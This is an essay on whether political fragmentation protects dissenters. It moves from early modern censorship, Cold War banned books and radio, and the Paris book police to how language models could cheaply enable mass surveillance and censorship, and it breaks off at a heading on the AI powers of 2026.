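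In a 1975 statistical study of 127 twenty-year generations of Western history, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found that political fragmentation tended to come before a rise in the number of eminent thinkers. In *Creative clusters, political fragmentation and cultural heterogeneity* (2004), he examined Asian civilisations and, according to Guptara's summary, again argued that fragmentation mattered. Like the counts of notable Europeans, his figures measure fame rather than dissent.

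Japan's religious history is a better test of whether rival rulers protect dissent than its economic growth is. In the sixteenth century, rival warlords admitted Jesuit missionaries, often to attract Portuguese trade, and one gave them the port of Nagasaki. By the early seventeenth century, Japan had perhaps 300,000 Christians. The Tokugawa family brought the warlords under its control, then banned Christianity throughout the country in 1614 and enforced the ban with executions. Some Christians kept their faith in secret for more than two centuries, but no lord could openly protect them.

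### Why divided systems ended

A lack of printing explains only part of what these societies lost, since the Song had printing and the Mongols still conquered them. But having few copies did make a written work easier to lose. When Mahmud's son took Isfahan in 1030, his troops plundered Ibn Sina's belongings, and most of a long philosophical work disappeared. If each copy of a book has a one in ten chance of lasting, three copies give the book a 27 per cent chance of survival, and a hundred make survival almost certain.

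Division more often ended in conquest, and even a small risk of conquest adds up over time. If one state has a 5 per cent chance of absorbing the others in any decade, the division has only about a 21 per cent chance of lasting three centuries. The earlier model leaves out this risk because it assumes a fixed number of rulers.

Rivalry did not reliably keep that risk low. *States and Wars* (2024), a later version of Chen and Ma's study, reports that wars with nomads and internal rebellions strengthened Chinese unity, while wars between farming states entrenched division. But its data begin in 221 BCE, so they leave out the most important counterexample, Qin's conquest of the other farming states, which ended that year.

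In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues give a geographical reason why China kept reuniting. They divided the world map into small hexagons and simulated states that grew by fighting their neighbours, with chance affecting when wars broke out and who won. China tended to unify and Europe to stay divided. Either mountains or the location of good farmland was enough to produce this difference. Northern China has one large, productive plain whose ruler could usually overpower the rest, whereas Europe's productive regions were separate and more evenly matched. The two regions unified at a similar pace only when the researchers removed the differences in both terrain and farmland. If this is right, Europe's rulers competed for so long partly because none had a base large enough to conquer the others.

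## Banned books and foreign radio in the Cold War

After 1945 two powers dominated Europe, and neither could take over the other without risking a ruinous war. The Soviet Union and its allies guarded their borders, let few citizens travel, and had censors read books before publication. The Cold War is therefore the closest historical case to a world in which a dissenter's most likely protector is their government's main rival. Banned writers in the Soviet bloc had two ways around the censors. In samizdat, readers illegally copied a text at home, usually on a typewriter. In tamizdat, a publisher abroad printed it, and travellers often smuggled copies back.

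### *Doctor Zhivago* and *The Gulag Archipelago*

In 1956 the poet Boris Pasternak offered his novel *Doctor Zhivago* to a Moscow journal, which rejected it for its hostile view of the revolution. He had already given a typescript to an Italian who was looking for books for Giangiacomo Feltrinelli, a publisher in Milan. Feltrinelli was a Communist, and Soviet officials and his own party pressed him to return the manuscript. Soviet officials also made Pasternak send telegrams asking for it back, but he let Feltrinelli know privately that he wanted the book published. It came out in Italian in November 1957.

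Few Russians could read that edition. The Christian Science Monitor reports that British intelligence sent the CIA two rolls of film showing the pages of *Doctor Zhivago*. A senior CIA officer wrote in April 1958 that the book could make Soviet citizens wonder what was wrong with a government that kept it from them. Pruitt writes that President Eisenhower's board for covert operations gave the CIA control of the project on condition that the American government's part in it stayed hidden.

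The CIA worked through the Dutch intelligence service. *The Zhivago Affair* (2015), an article in the CIA's own journal, records that the firm Mouton printed a thousand copies of *Doctor Zhivago* and that 365 of them went to Brussels, where more than 16,000 Soviet citizens had visas for the 1958 World's Fair. That was about one copy for every 44 visa holders. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, describes this edition as full of misprints and incomplete passages.

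Pasternak won the Nobel prize that October. The Soviet Writers' Union expelled him, and under heavy pressure he declined the prize and begged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to send him into exile. He died in 1960. A few months later a court sent his companion, Olga Ivinskaya, to a labour camp for receiving his foreign royalties.

Alexander Solzhenitsyn sent a microfilm of *The Gulag Archipelago*, his history of the Soviet labour camps, to the West in 1968, but delayed publication to protect the former prisoners who had helped him. In August 1973 the KGB, the Soviet security police, questioned one of his typists, Elizaveta Voronyanskaya, for five days and learned where to find a copy. She died soon afterwards, apparently by suicide. Solzhenitsyn now had no reason to wait, and in December YMCA-Press, a Russian émigré publisher in Paris, issued the first volume. Radio Liberty, an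 American station in Munich, read the book aloud to Soviet listeners. In February 1974 the Soviet government stripped Solzhenitsyn of his citizenship and flew him to West Germany, whose chancellor had already said he could live there.

Both books were published despite the ban because a copy was abroad, but people still in Moscow suffered for it. The first editions came from private publishers, not rival governments. Feltrinelli and YMCA-Press worked in countries whose laws let them print what they liked, and Feltrinelli defied a large political party in his own country to do it.

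Some texts nearly went unpublished in the West because Westerners turned them down. In 1968 the physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote an essay on intellectual freedom that circulated in samizdat. Cold War Radio Museum reports that a *New York Times* correspondent in Moscow refused a copy because he took it for a forgery and a provocation. The essay got out by another route, and a Russian émigré newspaper in New York later printed it.

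### *Kultura* and the covert book programme

Polish writers had their own émigré press. Jerzy Giedroyc started the journal *Kultura* in Rome in 1947, soon moved it to a house outside Paris, and edited it until he died in 2000. The poet Czesław Miłosz hid there when he broke with the Polish government in 1951, and in 1953 Giedroyc published Miłosz's study of intellectuals under communism, *The Captive Mind*. *Kultura*'s publishing house also printed Soviet authors, including Andrei Sinyavsky, who sent his work abroad under a false name. Soviet police identified him, and in 1966 a court sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp.

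People who smuggled *Kultura* into Poland risked prison too. In 1970 a Warsaw court jailed five young people for terms of three to four and a half years after some of them had carried its publications over the Tatra mountains from Czechoslovakia.

The CIA paid for a much larger traffic in books. Reisch's *Hot Books in the Cold War* credits S. S. Walker with the idea of a "mailing project" and G. C. Minden with developing it, and dates its height to 1957–1970. Western publishers and other front organisations posted books to named people in Eastern Europe, and later the programme also gave books to travellers to take home. Brendon, in *The CIA Book Club*, says that the agency also used trucks, trains, boats and the diplomatic bag, and sent printing presses and photocopiers as well as books.

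Estimates of how much the programme sent vary widely. The Sofia Globe's *Bombardment by book in war of words* (2013), a review of Reisch's history, gives "hundreds of thousands, if not millions" of books between 1957 and 1991. Other accounts often give about ten million items, including periodicals. Nobody knows how many people read the books, because censors seized some copies and others passed through many hands.

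### How many people listened

Foreign radio reached far more people than smuggled books did. Voice of America (VOA), the official American station, broadcast in Russian, as did the BBC and West Germany's Deutsche Welle. Radio Free Europe (RFE) broadcast to the Soviet Union's allies, and Radio Liberty broadcast to the Soviet Union. The CIA secretly funded both until 1971, and they later merged as RFE/RL.

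Western pollsters could not work in the Soviet Union, so a research unit of RFE/RL in Paris had independent institutes interview Soviet citizens travelling abroad. *Measuring the Audience to Western Broadcasters in the USSR*, by R. Eugene Parta, reports more than 50,000 interviews between 1972 and 1990. The travellers were more likely than other Soviet adults to be male, urban, educated, middle-aged and members of the Communist Party, so a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reweighted their answers to match the adult population.

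The Soviet authorities had screened the travellers for loyalty, and the model could not correct for this. Loyal citizens may have listened less than others or been less willing to admit it, either of which would make the estimates too low. But people curious enough to travel and talk to an interviewer might have listened more. The unit also worked for a broadcaster that benefited from large audiences, and Grutza, in *An Insider's View of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty*, describes Parta's later history of the unit as an insider's account. The estimates get some support from Soviet sociologists, who surveyed six cities in the late 1970s and early 1980s and also found large audiences.

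*Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* (Parta 2007) gives the share of adults each station reached in an average week. For most of this period, the USSR heavily jammed only Radio Liberty.

| Years | VOA | Radio Liberty | BBC | Deutsche Welle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–74 | 19% | 9% | 11% | 5% |
| 1975–76 | 19% | 6% | 8% | 6% |
| 1977–78 | 15% | 4% | 7% | 6% |
| 1979–80 | 15% | 7% | 8% | 5% |

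Parta is more confident in the figures for the 1980s, when Western stations together usually reached about a quarter of Soviet adults, or some 50 million people, each week. Similar surveys in Eastern Europe, where RFE was the main station, suggested that around half of adults were regular listeners.

The Soviet Union spent more on jamming than the West spent on the broadcasts. Jamming of VOA and the BBC began in 1948, stopped in 1963, resumed when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, and stopped again in 1973 as relations improved. It resumed in August 1980, during the strikes in Poland. Afterwards, 51 per cent of listeners in one sample said they tuned in less often. By 1984 the weekly audience had recovered, but people were listening fewer times a week and hearing fewer programmes, so the size of the weekly audience understates the effect of jamming.

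Soviet stations jammed Radio Liberty without a break from its first day in March 1953 until November 1988. Its weekly reach then rose from 10 per cent in 1988 to 16.8 per cent in the second half of 1989. Most of the new listeners came from other Western stations, and total listening increased only slightly. Politics was also changing fast in those months, so the end of jamming may not explain the whole rise.

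The biggest fall in listening to Western radio came between 1985 and 1986, when its weekly reach dropped from 25.6 to 18.9 per cent. There was no new jamming in that period, while Soviet newspapers and television were becoming livelier under Mikhail Gorbachev. Listening recovered after jamming ended.

### Did foreign broadcasts weaken the regimes?

People who disliked the government were more likely to listen, so comparing listeners with non-listeners cannot show what effect the broadcasts had. East Germany allows a better test, because most of the country could receive West German television but much of the area around Dresden could not.

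In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller used this difference to analyse a once-secret survey of East Germans from late 1988 and early 1989. They used residence in the Dresden district as an instrument for not watching West German television. East Germans who could watch it were more satisfied with life in the East and more supportive of the regime. The Dresden area also had more applications to leave the country. Kern and Hainmueller attribute these results to people watching mostly for entertainment, which made life under the dictatorship easier to bear.

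In a 2011 study of the protests that brought down the regime in 1989, Kern compared counties without West German television to similar counties with it and found no sign that television made the protests spread faster or farther. Both studies assume that Dresden did not differ from other places in some unmeasured way that mattered, which is hard to check.

Radio may have worked differently, since the listeners Parta studied said they tuned in mainly for information. Javier García-Arenas studied Russia's presidential election of June 1991, using chance variation in how the upper atmosphere carried Radio Liberty's signal. He reports that Boris Yeltsin, who defeated the Communist candidates, won more votes in places with better reception. But by then Russians could vote for an opponent of the party. For most of the Cold War, foreign radio kept banned ideas in circulation, but there is little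 evidence that this led to opposition.

### Each side helped the other's dissenters

In the earlier model, two harsh rulers who decide separately will both suppress an idea 81 per cent of the time. In the Cold War, a ban by one side often gave the other a reason to publish. If the second power suppressed only a tenth of what the first had banned, the chance that both would suppress an idea would be 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for Gibbon's fifteen independent states. Two hostile powers could therefore protect an idea well, as long as it embarrassed only one of them.

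The Soviet bloc helped American dissenters for similar reasons. Robert F. Williams, a Black activist from North Carolina who argued for armed self-defence against racist violence, fled to Cuba in 1961 to escape a kidnapping charge. He broadcast *Radio Free Dixie* from Havana to the American South. The novelist Howard Fast went to prison in 1950 for refusing to give a congressional committee the records of an organisation that helped refugees from Franco's Spain. American publishers then turned down his novel *Spartacus*, so he published it himself. Soviet publishers sold his books in huge numbers but dropped him after he left the Communist Party in 1957 over Stalin's crimes.

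Both powers paid much less attention to dissenters in friendly countries. Radio Liberty had its most powerful transmitters on a beach in Franco's Spain, and RFE sent many of its programmes from Portugal, another dictatorship. Spanish Communists opposed to Franco broadcast from Moscow and later from Bucharest, where Romanians could not have criticised their own government on the air. But Deutsche Welle and the BBC did broadcast critical news to Greece, a NATO member, under the military regime of 1967–1974.

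A dissenter could also lose support when his protector wanted better relations with his persecutor. VOA reported on *The Gulag Archipelago* as news but, unlike Radio Liberty, did not read it out at length. President Ford declined to meet Solzhenitsyn in July 1975, a few weeks before Ford was due to sign the Helsinki agreement with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

Rebels encouraged by foreign radio could not count on foreign help. During the Hungarian uprising of 1956, some Radio Free Europe programmes gave the rebels tactical advice, and one implied that Western aid might come. No aid came, and Soviet troops crushed the revolt.

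### Soviet citizens sent back after 1945

While Britain and the United States still needed Stalin's cooperation, they returned people who had already reached territory they controlled. At Yalta in February 1945, they agreed to send home the Soviet citizens their armies found, and the Soviet Union agreed to return British and American prisoners. More than two million people went back from areas under Western control. Many wanted to go, but Allied soldiers forced others. At Lienz in Austria, in June 1945, British troops beat Cossacks and their families to force them onto trains. Many of the men had fought for Germany, but the British also handed over émigrés who had left Russia after the revolution and had never been Soviet citizens.

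The historian Viktor Zemskov found records in the Soviet archives for about 4.2 million people who had returned to the Soviet Union from all directions by March 1946. About 58 per cent went home, a third went into the army or labour battalions, and 6.5 per cent were handed to the security police. Most were not dissenters, but any dissenters among them had no more protection than the rest.

Liechtenstein, which had no army, refused to return anyone by force. It had let in about 500 men of a Russian unit that had fought for Germany. A Soviet delegation persuaded some of them to go home, and most of the others eventually left for Argentina. Liechtenstein had no prisoners to recover from the Red Army and lay beyond its reach.

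### Georgi Markov

The Bulgarian writer Georgi Markov left his country in 1969 and settled in London, where he worked for the BBC. He also wrote talks for RFE that described the private lives and privileges of Bulgaria's leaders, including Todor Zhivkov, the head of the Communist Party. On 7 September 1978, near Waterloo Bridge, he felt a sting in his thigh and saw a man picking up an umbrella. He died four days later. The tiny metal pellet that doctors found in his leg had probably contained the poison ricin.

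Another Bulgarian exile, Vladimir Kostov, had survived a similar attack in Paris two weeks earlier. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, later said the KGB had supplied the weapon at Bulgaria's request, but no court has convicted anyone. Britain had admitted Markov, given him work and refused to silence him. That protected him from arrest but not from what is now called transnational repression, when a government silences critics abroad. His talks survived, and Bulgarians could publish them after the regime fell.

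### American broadcasters since 2025

The stations also depended on politics in Washington. In 1972 Senator J. William Fulbright tried to end the funding of RFE and Radio Liberty, which he regarded as relics of the Cold War, but Congress kept funding them. In 1993 the Clinton administration also proposed ending the funding, and the stations survived only by accepting a budget cut of about two-thirds and moving from Munich to Prague. On 14 March 2025 President Trump ordered the US Agency for Global Media, which runs VOA and funds the other stations, to shrink to the minimum the law required. Babel's *Voice of America resumes broadcasting in Ukrainian* reports that the agency put VOA's entire staff of more than 1,300 on leave.

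Neither Russia nor China forced this decision. The order's stated purpose was to reduce bureaucracy, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Trump administration illegally fired Voice of America director, federal appeals court rules* (2026) notes that officials also justified the cuts by objecting to what the stations broadcast. VOA had reached about 360 million people a week, according to ČT24's *Trumpova vláda propustila ředitele Hlasu Ameriky nelegálně, rozhodl soud*.

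Congress and the courts have reversed only part of the damage. Congress appropriated about $650 million for the agency for 2026. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled against the cuts and ordered VOA's staff back to work, but an appeals court paused the return (The UnPopulist, *Trump’s Botched Shuttering of Voice of America Means That Taxpayers Are Paying*, 2026). In July 420 people were still on paid leave, the cost of which Newhouse puts at $3.2 million every two weeks (*Cut first, measure later*, 2026). On 10 November the appeals court also ruled that officials had illegally tried to fire VOA's director, Michael Abramowitz. Only an independent board could approve his removal, and Trump had dismissed six of its seven members (TheWrap, *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*).

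Save VOA, a group campaigning to restore the station, reports in its *Timeline of the VOA shutdown* that VOA was broadcasting in eight languages in October 2026, down from 49 before the order. The Ukrainian service had resumed, but VOA was still not broadcasting in English.

RFE/RL went to court over its funding in 2025 and received emergency money from the European Union. It was still operating in June 2026, when its Ukrainian service, Радіо Свобода, announced that RFE/RL would have a new president in the autumn. Radio Free Asia (2026), which broadcasts to China and its neighbours, has kept its language teams working on contract. It pays for a little shortwave radio itself because it no longer has access to the government's transmitters. It plans to rebuild over two years, starting with Korean and Mandarin.

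In October the agency told the judge that the lawsuits over VOA were moot because its policy had changed. The journalists and unions who had sued disagreed, telling him on 30 November that the agency had not done enough to revive VOA and asking him to make it disclose its plans (Brill 2026, *Reporters, Unions Want USAGM To Explain VOA Revival Plan*).

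## What early modern states could not enforce, and what AI lets a state enforce

For decades, Soviet officials could vet every citizen who travelled abroad and jam foreign radio stations. Hardly any government before 1800 could have done anything comparable. Some of the freedom that supporters of the fragmentation thesis attribute to Europe's many states may therefore have come from those states' weakness. If so, advanced AI could remove much of the protection for dissent even if borders stayed the same.

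In the earlier model, a ruler who decides to suppress an idea always succeeds. Suppose instead that each ruler decides to suppress an idea nine times in ten, but succeeds in only a fraction e of those attempts. The chance that n independent rulers all suppress it is then (0.9e)ⁿ.

| How often orders work (e) | 1 ruler | 2 rulers | 15 rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 7% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 45% | 20% | under 0.01% |
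| 100% | 90% | 81% | 21% |

An idea is almost as safe under a single ruler whose orders work 30 per cent of the time as under fifteen rulers whose orders always work. Better enforcement also increases the risk to the idea more when there are few rulers. Raising e, the share of orders that work, from 50 to 100 per cent adds 21 percentage points to the risk with fifteen rulers and 61 points with two.

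### The Paris book police

State capacity is a government's ability to learn what people do and to enforce its orders. Paris had more of it than most places. The crown appointed a lieutenant general of police there in 1667, and *Keeping you in the dark* (Bauer, 2023) calls the force he led the first modern police.

The easiest place to stop a book was the printing shop. The crown limited Paris in principle to 36 master printers, and guild officers had to inspect every shop at least once every three months. *Dans les archives de la police (du livre)* (Mellot and Boyer, 2011) publishes the record of one such inspection, from February 1744. It lists 47 shops, more than the limit because printers' widows could keep the business, and 247 presses in the 45 shops with figures. The officers wrote down each title in progress, who had ordered it and whether it had permission. But they were inspecting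 their own colleagues, and they left blank the entry for the royal printing house, the largest in the city.

Joseph d'Hémery, who became inspector of the book trade in 1748, wanted to know about the authors as well. Within five years he had files on 501 people, 434 of them active writers. Robert Darnton, in *A Police Inspector Sorts His Files*, thinks this was about a third of all the writers in France, though nearly all of them lived in Paris. D'Hémery used a printed form with six headings: name, age, birthplace, description, address and history. He filled it in from spies' reports, interrogations in the Bastille, and gossip from landladies, jilted lovers and rival booksellers. One informer claimed to have visited him up to three times a day, in a letter quoted in Gersmann's *Un aperçu de « la vie des autres »* (2012).

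The forms also show how hard it was to know who or where anyone was. D'Hémery's description of Voltaire was "Tall, dry, and the bearing of a satyr." To record one poet's address, he had to specify the wig maker's house, the floor and the door. In July 1752 he noted a report that another writer had died insane, and in December he added, "That isn't true." Passports had no photographs. In June 1791 Louis XVI left Paris disguised as a servant, on a passport made out for a Russian baroness. News of his escape could travel no faster than a horse, and he got more than 200 kilometres before anyone stopped him.

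Weak policing was still dangerous. Forty-five of the 434 writers, about one in ten, went to a state prison at least once. Money was a gentler means of control, since few authors could live from their books and most wanted a post or pension from a powerful patron. The lieutenant general of police helped one destitute pamphleteer get a job on the official *Gazette de France*.

### Malesherbes and the *Encyclopédie*

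D'Hémery was loyal to Church and king and horrified by atheism, but he admired talent, even in writers he considered bad subjects. His contemporary Malesherbes, who directed the royal censors from 1750 to 1763, went much further and secretly helped authors he was supposed to suppress.

In 1752 the royal council banned the first two volumes of the *Encyclopédie*, the reference work edited by Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert, partly for undermining royal authority. Diderot's daughter later wrote that Malesherbes warned her father that he would order a search for his papers the next day. When Diderot said he could not find a safe place for them in time, Malesherbes offered to keep them in his own house, where nobody would look. *L'éditeur comme censeur* (Chartier, 2011) dates the warning to 1752, and *The banned Encyclopaedia* (Université Paris Nanterre) dates it to 1759.

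In 1759 the high court in Paris condemned the Encyclopédie, and the crown revoked its licence and ordered the publishers to refund their subscribers. Malesherbes kept the refund order from circulating widely. He then licensed volumes of illustrations that the publishers could put the subscribers' money toward, and he let them print the remaining text in France with a false Neuchâtel address. The last ten volumes of text came out together in 1765. Malesherbes later claimed that he had never tried to find out where the publishers had printed them.

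Some of Malesherbes's subordinates had similar sympathies, and sixteen contributors to the *Encyclopédie* were royal censors. The publisher, André Le Breton, was more timid. After Diderot had approved the proofs, Le Breton secretly cut or rewrote parts of 46 articles to avoid losing the permission Malesherbes had given.

France also had several authorities with power over books, including the royal book office, the high court and the theology faculty. An author might escape one and be punished by another. The high court condemned Rousseau's *Émile*, for example, even though Malesherbes had protected it.

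Malesherbes's office gave many books a "tacit permission", which let them circulate without the king's public approval. The average number of these permissions per year rose from 17 in 1730–46 to 79 in 1751–63 and 178 in 1764–86. The office was lenient partly because a book banned in France made money for printers in Switzerland or the Dutch Republic. Strict censorship would have cost French firms less if customs officers could have stopped every smuggler, or if there had been no foreign presses. France's weak enforcement and Europe's division therefore each made the other more useful to dissenters, and it is probably impossible to say how much of the freedom came from either one.

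Despite this leniency, the authorities sent 383 people to the Bastille for book offences between 1750 and 1779, by Chartier's count. Of these, 141 were authors, who stayed six months on average. Chartier places all these years under Malesherbes, but Antoine de Sartine had succeeded Malesherbes by 1763, according to Primary Sources on Copyright. A poor pamphleteer was more likely to be jailed than a well-connected philosopher, who could hope for a warning from the chief censor.

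### What it costs to read everything

D'Hémery could act only on texts that somebody noticed and reported to him, but a language model can read everything a government collects.

Suppose ten million people each write about 2,000 English words a day. That is about 2,700 tokens each, the units in which language models process text, and 27 billion tokens in total. Reading it all would take about 170,000 human censors, each reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, or one censor for every 60 people. The Stasi, East Germany's security police, had about one full-time employee for every 180 people in 1989.

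At $0.07 per million tokens, a model could read all this for about $1,900 a day. OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano model, launched in August 2025 at $0.05 per million input tokens, could read it for $1,350 a day. The full GPT-5 model, at $1.25 per million, would cost about $34,000 a day, or around $12 million a year, which is still very little for a government.

The sum leaves out several things, including the instructions that tell the model what to look for. Repeating them with every message can cost more than reading the messages. If each person sends 30 messages and the operator adds 500 tokens of instructions to each, the input rises from 27 billion to 177 billion tokens. With a five-token verdict on each message, GPT-5 nano would cost about $9,450 a day. Checking each person's messages together would reduce this to about $1,600.

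Obtaining messages costs a government more than reading them. It has to compel companies to hand them over, then store them and match accounts to people. If the messages are encrypted, it usually needs access to the phone itself, and hacking phones one by one costs far more than reading the text. *“Transnational Repression” and U.S. Policy*, from the Congressional Research Service, cites an intelligence estimate that at least 74 countries bought commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023. In June 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed that spyware made by the company Paragon had infected the iPhones of two journalists in Europe.

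The model would also flag many innocent people. If one in a thousand of 10 million people writes something forbidden on a given day, and the model catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 9,000 offenders and 99,900 innocent people. Only about one flagged person in twelve will have broken the rule. However, GPT-5 could reread everything the flagged people wrote that day for under $400, and a government that only wanted to hide their posts might not care about the mistakes.

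### AI in censorship

*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) described AI systems as already assisting, and sometimes replacing, the thousands of people who censored the Chinese internet by hand. Chinese censors had tolerated much criticism and concentrated on posts that might lead to collective action. Language models can also interpret subtler writing. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 texts, apparently meant for a language model that would flag sensitive content. The texts included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty, and a passage about the loss of power that used the saying "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter".

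Hints of that kind used to worry censors. In 1751 a French censor, the abbé Guiroy, asked Malesherbes's office to give a novel to somebody else because he could not tell who its allusions were aimed at. The leaked dataset suggests that someone in China wanted a machine to recognise such hints. It does not show who built the system, how well it worked or whether anyone used it.

Censorship also affects what language models write. Since 2023 China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". In a 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus*, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared how Chinese and foreign models answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often and tended to give shorter, less accurate answers. The difference also appeared in English, so censored Chinese training text can't fully explain it. Developers who remove answers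 to keep the government's approval are in much the same position as Le Breton, whose readers could not see the cuts. A person who receives a short, bland answer may not notice that anything is missing either.

### The "AI-tocracy" study and its sequel

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, is the best-known attempt to measure the political effect of such technology, though it studies cameras rather than text. It combines news reports of unrest in China with government purchasing records, and finds that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest. To test whether the technology worked, the economists looked at weather that usually makes protests more likely. Such weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. Companies that won these contracts also later developed more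 software, for both government and commercial customers.

These results suggest that repression and innovation can support each other, which counts against the competition claim that a ruler who represses his people falls behind his rivals. But a contract does not show how the police used the cameras, and places that bought them may have strengthened their police in other ways too. And the study measures protests, which can decline while people keep sharing banned ideas.

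In a later study of exports, the same economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. So a government doesn't need its own AI industry to benefit. Neither study covers language models.

### Identifying and punishing authors

An author such as Spinoza could leave his name off a book and rely on the printer to keep quiet. In China, people have to register phone numbers and online accounts under their real names, so the police often don't need AI to identify a writer. AI is more useful where people write anonymously. In a 2023 study, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich asked language models to infer personal details, such as location, income and sex, from Reddit comments. The best model was right up to 85 per cent of the time. Knowing a writer's town and approximate income greatly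 shortens the list of suspects, though it isn't enough to identify the writer.

Imprisoning an author in eighteenth-century France required a royal order, officers to find him and a cell. With software, a state can impose smaller penalties on far more people. Chinese courts already put people who ignore their judgments on a blacklist that bars them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets, and a government could treat dissenters the same way. Karpa and colleagues also describe friction, in which censors make information slow or tedious to reach instead of banning it openly.

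Quiet methods can avoid the backlash that visible repression often causes. When Saudi Arabia arrested well-known online activists, more people searched for their names. The Paris police tried to avoid attention by arresting people at night and refusing to answer their families' letters. Bauer argues that this secrecy backfired, because people imagined horrors that the government never officially denied. Relatives ask questions after an arrest, but if a state limits how many people see a post, its author may conclude that nobody was interested.

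Automation could also remove officials like Malesherbes. He was able to save Diderot's papers because the search order had to go through him and nobody recorded that he had warned Diderot. If software chose the targets and logged every instruction, fewer people could help, and those who did would be easier to catch. Governments would still depend on engineers and managers, who could refuse to cooperate or leak what they knew.

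### Reaching critics abroad

French police had some success beyond their borders. According to d'Hémery's files, they pursued the pamphleteer François-Antoine Chevrier through Germany and the Low Countries and were close to catching him when he died in Rotterdam. Seaward (2013) studied French efforts to control foreign publishers between 1770 and 1789 and found that France, with help from foreign officials, could often stop defamatory books from circulating in very large numbers.

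Governments still rely heavily on this kind of help. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, recorded 126 physical incidents of transnational repression in 2025, bringing the total since 2014 to 1,375 (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan 2026, *Collaboration and Resistance*). At least 54 governments have tried to silence critics abroad in that time. Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* names China, Vietnam and Russia as the worst offenders that year. Killings like Georgi Markov's are the most notorious cases, but 97 of the 126 incidents were detentions or unlawful deportations, which usually need the cooperation of the country where the victim lives.

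In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghur men back to China after holding them for more than a decade. Other countries had offered to take the men, but Thailand did not let them go there. A Thai minister said that sending them back avoided "retaliation from China".

Critics are not always safe in democracies either. In 2025 the United States deported a Russian dissident to Russia, where the authorities arrested him. Governments also misuse Interpol, which passes arrest requests between national police forces. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan link at least 11 of the 2025 incidents to such requests. Interpol's review team has 45 people to check more than 10,000 wanted-person notices a year.

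None of these figures measures what AI has added, and they cover only physical incidents, not hacking or online threats. The Congressional Research Service quotes an American intelligence assessment that governments would probably use generative AI against critics abroad, but the assessments for 2025 and 2026 do not discuss the subject. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with the code for a monitoring tool, which they described as a way to find posts about protests in Western countries and report them to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used it that way. If such tools work, a government could watch every émigré who posts in public, instead of only the few famous enough to justify sending an agent.

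### Errors, evasion and tools for dissenters

A government that relies on surveillance can misjudge what its people think. Karpa and colleagues explain that heavy censorship leaves rulers dependent on reports from regional officials and the security services, who have their own interests. AI could let a ruler check those reports against what people write. But people who know that a machine is reading their messages will write what is safe, and the ruler may wrongly conclude that they are content. Local officials could also adjust the software to hide complaints about themselves, much as Qing officials misled the emperor about disasters.

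Censorship can lead people to learn how to evade it. When China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, many users got around the block with virtual private networks, which hide a user's connection from the censor. The networks also gave them access to other banned sites and political material they had not been looking for.

AI helps dissenters too. In December 2023 the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister, used a copy of his voice to deliver a speech based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, journalists used computer-generated presenters to read the news so that the police could not identify the journalists. A model can also rewrite a text to disguise its author's style. Translating a 100,000-word book with GPT-5 nano would have cost less than ten cents at its launch price, so exiled writers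 could afford to publish in far more languages than Castellio's friends in Basel could. Someone would still need to correct the translations.

These tools mainly help with the fifth condition, the work's return to readers. They do much less for people the government can already reach. Khan, for example, was still in prison after his speech. Dissenters also have to trust the software they use. In March 2025 hackers sent senior members of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation, a Uyghur-language word processor. Citizen Lab found that it was a copy of a genuine program to which the hackers had added spyware.

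## Whether two or three AI powers would leave dissenters a refuge

The World Uyghur Congress, whose members those hackers attacked, has its headquarters in Munich. Germany lets it work there, and China has not been able to make Germany close it. But Germany is not an AI power, meaning a state, alone or together with its developers, that controls advanced AI able to change the balance of power. If only two or three AI powers emerge, other countries may rely on them for defence, industry and software. Those countries would then find it harder to shelter anyone an AI power wanted silenced, and dissenters would depend mostly on what two or three governments decided.

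### The model with two or three rulers

In the earlier model, each harsh power suppresses nine ideas in ten, so two that decide separately both suppress the same idea 81 per cent of the time, and three all do so 73 per cent of the time. The table adds a liberal power, committed to free expression, that suppresses only one idea in ten. I assume that when the powers act together, they suppress an idea nine times in ten.

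| Powers | Never act as one | Act as one 30% of the time | Always act as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two harsh | 81% | 84% | 90% |
| Three harsh | 73% | 78% | 90% |
| One harsh, one liberal | 9% | 33% | 90% |
| Two harsh, one liberal | 8% | 33% | 90% |

Agreement between two harsh powers raises the risk to an idea by at most nine percentage points, because little protection is left to lose. Agreement matters far more when one power is liberal. If the two act together three times in ten, the risk rises from 9 to 33 per cent, even though the liberal power has not changed its laws. The risk would be lower if the liberal power insisted on its own standards in every negotiation, but Britain and the United States did not do so in 1945, when they sent Soviet citizens back to Stalin.

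The liberal power also has to stay liberal. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of turning harsh in any decade and never turns back. After fifty years, it has a 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, chance of still being liberal, and the risk to an idea with two independent powers has risen from 9 to about 25 per cent. Early modern exiles often saw a host turn harsh, but they usually had somewhere else to go. When Mary Tudor made England Catholic again, Ochino left for Zurich.

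### The AI powers of 2026

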